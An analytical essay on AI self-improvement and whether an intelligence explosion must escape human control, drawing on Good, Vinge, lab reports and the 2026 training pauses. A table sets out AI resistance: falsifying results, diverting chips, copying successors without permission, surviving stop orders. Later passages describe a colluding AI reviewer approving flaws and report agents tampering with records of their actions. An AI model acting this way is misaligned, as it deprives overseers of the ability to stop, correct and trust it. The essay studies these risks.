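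OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates all three models in that family "High" for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but none "High" for self-improvement. These ratings don't cover the models OpenAI released later that year. In September, OpenAI said it had an automated research intern. That could be true of a model that isn't rated "High" for self-improvement, because an intern may handle only short, well-defined tasks, while "High" requires the equivalent of a mid-career engineer for every researcher.

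Anthropic's thresholds are harder to assess from outside. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't speaking for the project, went further in a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. Based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research had already been crossed.

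Cotra may be right about the policy even though people still take part in the research, because the policy's threshold is based on speed. The same evidence would look less alarming if the company measured autonomy. METR heard in its interviews that research at Anthropic speeds up mainly because AI assists people, not because AI makes contributions entirely by itself. McCandlish likewise said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

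### Small loops have closed, but the large one has not

Some loops in AI research already run by themselves. When Claude speeds up training code, it changes the code, runs it, reads the result and tries again, without needing a person until it finishes. The agents that studied how weak models can supervise strong ones ran a longer loop of proposing ideas, testing them and sharing their findings. These loops have a fixed goal and a score that a computer can calculate. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works the same way.

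People still make several decisions in the large loop, which runs from one generation of Claude to the next. They choose which possible improvements to pursue, decide whether a promising result from a small experiment justifies a large training run, and approve the new model. AI does much of the work between those decisions, so this is recursive self-improvement in the wide sense, but the loop is not closed.

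One objection is that choosing the right problem is the part of research that matters most, so automating everything else wouldn't bring AI much closer to improving itself. Anthropic replies that major new ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. The company estimates that setting the direction makes up less than a tenth of the work.

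If that is right, human judgement would limit the speed of research less than one might expect. By Amdahl's law, if people did 5% of the work at their usual speed and everything else took no time, research would go 20 times as fast. An intelligence explosion would then be possible while people chose every research direction. But this calculation leaves out the time experiments take, and it requires people to make good decisions 20 times as often. Anthropic already has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue, so its staff may need more time to choose among them.

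Anthropic thinks that in the most likely near-term future, AI does most of the development while people continue to set directions and judge results. It says that a closed loop is not inevitable and that nobody knows whether current training methods can give AI good research judgement. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express. A company's target is weak evidence about when it will succeed, especially when the company needs to attract investors.

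METR found some signs that AI will soon make more contributions on its own. Better scores on fixed tasks wouldn't be enough to show that the large loop was closing, because AI is already superhuman at some of them. Stronger evidence would be an AI that chose a new research direction, tested it in small experiments and correctly predicted that the direction would improve a full-sized model, all without anyone correcting it. To close the loop, AI would have to repeat this with each successor.

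## Must self-improvement run beyond human control?

People at the companies that build AI still choose the research directions and approve each new model. According to the control claim, they couldn't keep doing so through a singularity, because the self-improvement that drives it must go beyond human control. "Singularity" again means an intelligence explosion unless otherwise stated.

### Good's condition and Vinge's runaway

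Worries about control are older than the idea of an intelligence explosion. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a warning that Alan Turing gave in 1951. Turing thought people should feel greatly humbled even if they could keep cleverer machines "in a subservient position", for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. He could imagine a machine that surpassed people and still obeyed them.

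Good also treated control as a separate question. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an explosion could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

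In his best-known statement, from a 1965 paper, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought the machine had to be docile for people to safely leave inventing to machines, but that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen once such a machine existed, whether or not it was docile.

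The condition looks circular. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that Good expected people to have to ask the machine how to control it, rather than work that out themselves. Its answer would be worth little unless it was already docile. People can avoid this circularity only where they can check an answer without trusting whoever gave it. Mathematicians can do this with a proof written in Lean, because a small program can verify every step even if hardly anyone has read the proof, but nobody has a program that can verify that an AI's successor will obey an order to stop.

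Vinge quoted Good's passage, including its condition, and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge described the singularity as an event in which change would become "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". By that description, an intelligence explosion that people could halt wouldn't be a singularity. But Vinge also called the singularity the point where people must discard their models of the world. That leaves the question of control open, because people can sometimes stop a machine they can't predict, just as a spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still unplug it.

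Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. The comparison is weak in one respect, since people would have designed and trained the machine and would own its power supply. But it does show that intelligence alone is no reason to expect obedience, so people would have to meet Good's condition deliberately.

Good later lost confidence that people would keep control of such machines. His 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat found a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent a takeover by machines. He had changed his mind about what people would do, but he hadn't made loss of control part of the definition of an intelligence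 explosion, and people might be able to remove the competition he blamed.

### Delegation, incomprehension and resistance

People could lose control through delegation, if they handed over decisions and stopped looking at the results. They could lose it through incomprehension, if they kept looking but could no longer follow the work. They could also lose it through resistance, if AI systems acted against their decisions. The table shows what each would involve at the main steps of building a successor.

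| Step | Delegation | Incomprehension | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting research goals | People give a broad aim and let AI choose the projects | AI proposes projects whose purpose people can't assess | AI pursues a project that people rejected or never saw |
| Judging results | AI marks its own work | Reviewers approve results they don't understand | AI falsifies results or hides them |
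| Obtaining computing power | AI draws on a standing budget | People grant requests without knowing what they are for | AI diverts chips or gains access to machines elsewhere |
| Training and releasing successors | Release is automatic once a model passes its tests | People sign off on models they can't evaluate | AI trains or copies a successor without permission |
| An order to stop | Nobody gives one | People can't tell when to give one | AI has to survive it |

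Only resistance requires an AI that can survive an order to stop, and continuing to improve itself after that would be very hard. A copy that escaped to a few rented computers might do serious harm, but to keep improving it would need enough computing power to develop better successors. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems could keep operating outside their developers' infrastructure, as networks that are hard to contain. Such a network would be beyond human control, but its self-improvement might be slow unless it found many more chips or a way to improve an existing model with little computing power.

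Oversight can fail because people delegate the work of improving AI or don't understand it, even if the AI has no goals its developers don't share. Whether people also lose control depends on whether they can still stop, redirect or reverse the work. They can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. For example, engineers who don't understand a system can switch it off, but they can't tell it how to change course. They can also go back to an earlier model, unless a flaw entered several generations ago and nobody knows which model was the last without it.

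A working off switch can also become useless if people depend on the AI it controls. If a company relied on AI for its research, its security and most of its products, stopping the AI would stop the company, so its managers would have strong reasons not to use the switch even though they could.

### Speed

Vinge's argument that confinement can't work depends on how fast the AI thinks. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner at home by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. If the captors took a day to consider a piece of advice, the prisoner would have the equivalent of more than 2,700 years to prepare the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that also set them free.

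This argument assumes a prisoner who wants to escape, so it applies to an AI that resists control. It is also less persuasive for AI development than for conversation. An AI that thought a million times faster than its developers would still have to wait for experiments and training runs, and its developers could use that time to check its work. Even in conversation, the prisoner learns about the captors only as fast as they reply, although a very capable prisoner might need few replies.

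The problem already exists in a milder form, since Claude writes code faster than Anthropic's engineers can read it. Institutions are even slower than engineers, and Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare their responses in advance. Ord adds that if each new model were a much bigger step than the last, society would lose its chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do before facing very powerful ones.

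Faster progress favours threats over defences in some fields, but not all. Chan and colleagues note that in computer security, AI could speed up both attack and protection. In biology, AI could help to design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. AI could also speed up research on how to oversee AI, but that research would have to keep pace with the systems being overseen for humans to stay in control.

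### Losing the ability to understand

As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. Chan and colleagues consider this one of the main ways in which automation would weaken oversight. Anthropic quotes one employee who had written no code for about five months, and another who said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The company selected these anecdotes, and neither employee had lost control of anything, but the second remark illustrates how people can stop understanding work they delegate.

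One remedy is to have AI check AI, and Anthropic already uses an automated reviewer for its code. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and report that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. A reviewer with the same training as the system it reviews may share its blind spots. A reviewer whose aims differ from its developers' could approve flaws on purpose, and Ord warns that a single such AI might corrupt all its successors.

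Anthropic warns that unintended behaviour could also compound from one generation of models to the next without any AI planning it. Suppose a model does something its developers would object to in one action out of 10,000, and each successor does so 50% more often than the model that built it. After ten generations, the rate is about one in 170. If each round of testing and retraining instead removes a third of the problem, the rate after ten generations is below one in 500,000. The outcome depends on whether each round corrects more of the behaviour than it adds, and self-improvement doesn't guarantee either result. Anthropic is least certain about this point, and says people may not manage to build the tools to tell whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

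### A loop that needs permission

One response is to require human permission for every improvement. Scientists from China and the West proposed this in March 2024 at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires that no AI be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao among the signatories.

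The wording is stricter than a ban on unauthorised self-improvement. An AI must not be *able* to improve itself without permission, so a promise not to, or a record of never having done so, wouldn't be enough. It must need people's assistance as well as their approval. A closed loop, in which AI does all the work on its successor, would therefore cross the line even if a person approved every generation. Recursive self-improvement in the wide sense would not cross it, as long as people kept doing some essential part.

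The rule leaves unclear how much a single approval can cover. When an engineer asks Claude to make some training code faster and Claude revises it hundreds of times, the engineer has arguably approved all of the revisions. If one approval can cover an afternoon's work, it might also cover a year's, and the rule would then permit almost anything.

To enforce the red lines, IDAIS called on governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines, so regulators wouldn't have to prove that they will. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* has developers make that case to their national authorities. These proposals show what their supporters want, but they aren't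 evidence that the measures would work. The scientists in Beijing acknowledged that enforcement would need better governance and technical methods than existed.

### How much would approval slow things down?

Ord lists human control, speed limits and enforced pauses among the possible restrictions on self-improvement, but he doesn't calculate their effects. The simple calculation below is an inference from his theorem and uses invented numbers.

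Suppose AI needs 12 weeks to build its first successor and half as long for each one after that, and every round makes the system 10% more capable. Without people, the rounds take:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 weeks

Infinitely many rounds fit into 24 weeks, so capability passes every finite level and the model has a mathematical singularity.

Now suppose people review each new system for a week before it can start on the next. The first n rounds then take:

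24 × (1 − ½ⁿ) + n weeks

Because the review sets a minimum length for each round, Ord's theorem rules out a mathematical singularity. But 28 rounds still fit into a year, which makes the system 1.1²⁸, or about 14 times, as capable. If every machine cycle had taken 12 weeks, only four rounds would have fitted into the year, with or without the reviews, and the system would have become about 1.5 times as capable.

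The explosion still happens with a human review and decision before every round. Twenty-four of the 28 rounds come in the second half of the year, and at 12 weeks each they would have taken five and a half years.

The length of the review matters a great deal, as the table shows.

| Human review per round | Rounds in a year | Gain in capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinitely many by week 24 | No finite limit |
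| One day | 196 | About 130 million times |
| One week | 28 | About 14 times |
| Four weeks | 7 | About 1.9 times |

No real process would follow the one-day row to the end, because research and training take time and good ideas run out. Human approval reduces progress much less when the machines are slow too. If their part of a round always took at least three weeks, 13 rounds would fit into a year without reviews, for a gain of about 3.5 times, and ten would fit with a week's review each, for a gain of about 2.6 times.

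If these assumptions are even possible, an intelligence explosion doesn't require loss of control, because one workable route refutes a claim of necessity. But the arithmetic doesn't show that the approvals would be meaningful. Reviewers would still have only a week to judge each more capable system, and by the end of the year they would be examining one 14 times as capable as the system they began with. If they approved whatever they couldn't fault, they would be approving systems they didn't understand.

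Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to make approval more meaningful. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, or allow further development only with adequate monitoring. They could require companies to run certain tests on networks with no outside connection. Independent auditors could work inside AI companies, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power plants. Companies and data-centre operators could also prepare ways to halt particular research jobs without shutting everything down.

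The control claim is much stronger if "singularity" means a mathematical singularity. An essential human step of fixed length in every round would prevent one, so people could at most watch the rounds and keep the power to interrupt them. Even that power would eventually fail, because any fixed delay in carrying out an order to stop, however short, would become longer than the time remaining. In the example without reviews, less than four hours remain after the tenth round, when the system is only 2.6 times as capable as at the start, so an order that took four hours to carry out would come too late. People would have to stop the process early, though a real process would probably hit some other limit first.

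### The pressure to check less

By the end of the year with week-long reviews, the machines' part of each round takes almost no time, so the company is nearly always waiting for its reviewers. A competitor that reviewed its systems in a day would finish about seven rounds in the time the first company took to finish one. Companies could lose control without anyone deciding to give it up, if each shortened its reviews a little to keep up with the others.

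Vinge thought competitive pressure would defeat any safeguard. Drexler had argued that people could use superhuman systems safely by confining them or building rules into them, and examining the results. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make a system clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. He thought laws would fail too, because the economic and military advantages of automation are so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else gained them first.

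This is a good argument that control is hard to keep, but Vinge presented it as close to a proof. Safeguards don't always make a product less useful, since customers also pay for systems that do what they ask. A law can also change what competitors gain by skipping safeguards, if it binds all of them and someone can detect violations. Vinge didn't think people were powerless. He compared them to someone who sets off an avalanche and can choose where to give the first push, although choosing how the process starts doesn't give them control once it is moving.

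The difficult part of a pause is detecting whether every laboratory has stopped. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. For a pause to achieve much, well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. The company notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a laboratory that secretly carried on could take the lead. Countries have built ways to verify arms treaties, such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but it took them decades.

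Controlling one company's self-improvement loop is therefore different from controlling self-improvement in general. A laboratory that can stop its own systems at any moment may still be unable to prevent an intelligence explosion, because another laboratory continues. The overall outcome might then be outside anyone's control even if each laboratory controls its own loop.

### Whose control?

The control claim would be false if anyone could stop the process, even just five executives. Chan and colleagues treat control by so few people as a danger of its own. Governments, companies and branches of the state restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state with a modest military lead might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, which could tempt its rivals to strike first. Within a country, a leader who automated the work of officials and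 soldiers would need fewer people to cooperate.

Measures that preserve human control can further concentrate power. A self-improvement loop may be easiest to stop if there is only one, in one place, as Good's proposal for one machine under the United Nations suggests. But whoever ran that machine would have enormous power. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the legal means to slow AI research could use them against every company except the one it favours.

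Spreading the technology more widely helps keep any one group from dominating the others, but it also increases the number of self-improvement loops that someone would have to stop. So people who agree that self-improvement should stay under human control can still disagree about whether concentrating or spreading the technology would achieve that.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their AI training in 2026 after safety incidents. People ordered the pauses, and the companies carried them out while competing commercially. This is good evidence against the view that people have already lost control of AI. It also counts against Vinge's view that competition leaves no room to stop, at least for pauses that don't set a company back too far.

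The pauses are much weaker evidence about a closed loop. People still had to approve each large training run, so to pause one, the companies mainly had to withhold approval. The pauses therefore tested managers' willingness to stop, but hardly tested whether an AI system could carry on against their wishes. According to Chan and colleagues, the OpenAI agents involved in the July Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

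In these cases the pauses came after the incidents, which is how most safety rules develop. That works when the first failure is small enough to recover from. It would work less well if each generation were a large step beyond the last, or if nobody noticed a flaw until several successors had inherited it.

Both companies also made the decision themselves. Anthropic had written in June that any single laboratory could pause immediately, but that a pause would mostly change who was ahead. A company that pauses alone shows that it controls its own systems, but it may lose the lead to a competitor that checks its systems less.

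As AI takes over more of the work between human approvals, a pause will set a company back further, and fewer of its staff will understand what they are stopping. Companies could test how much control they still have before they need it. They could order an unannounced halt in the middle of a long automated research project, confirm that every copy of the AI had stopped, and then ask the staff to explain what the project had changed. A company that could stop every copy but could not explain the changes would no longer know when to stop the AI.
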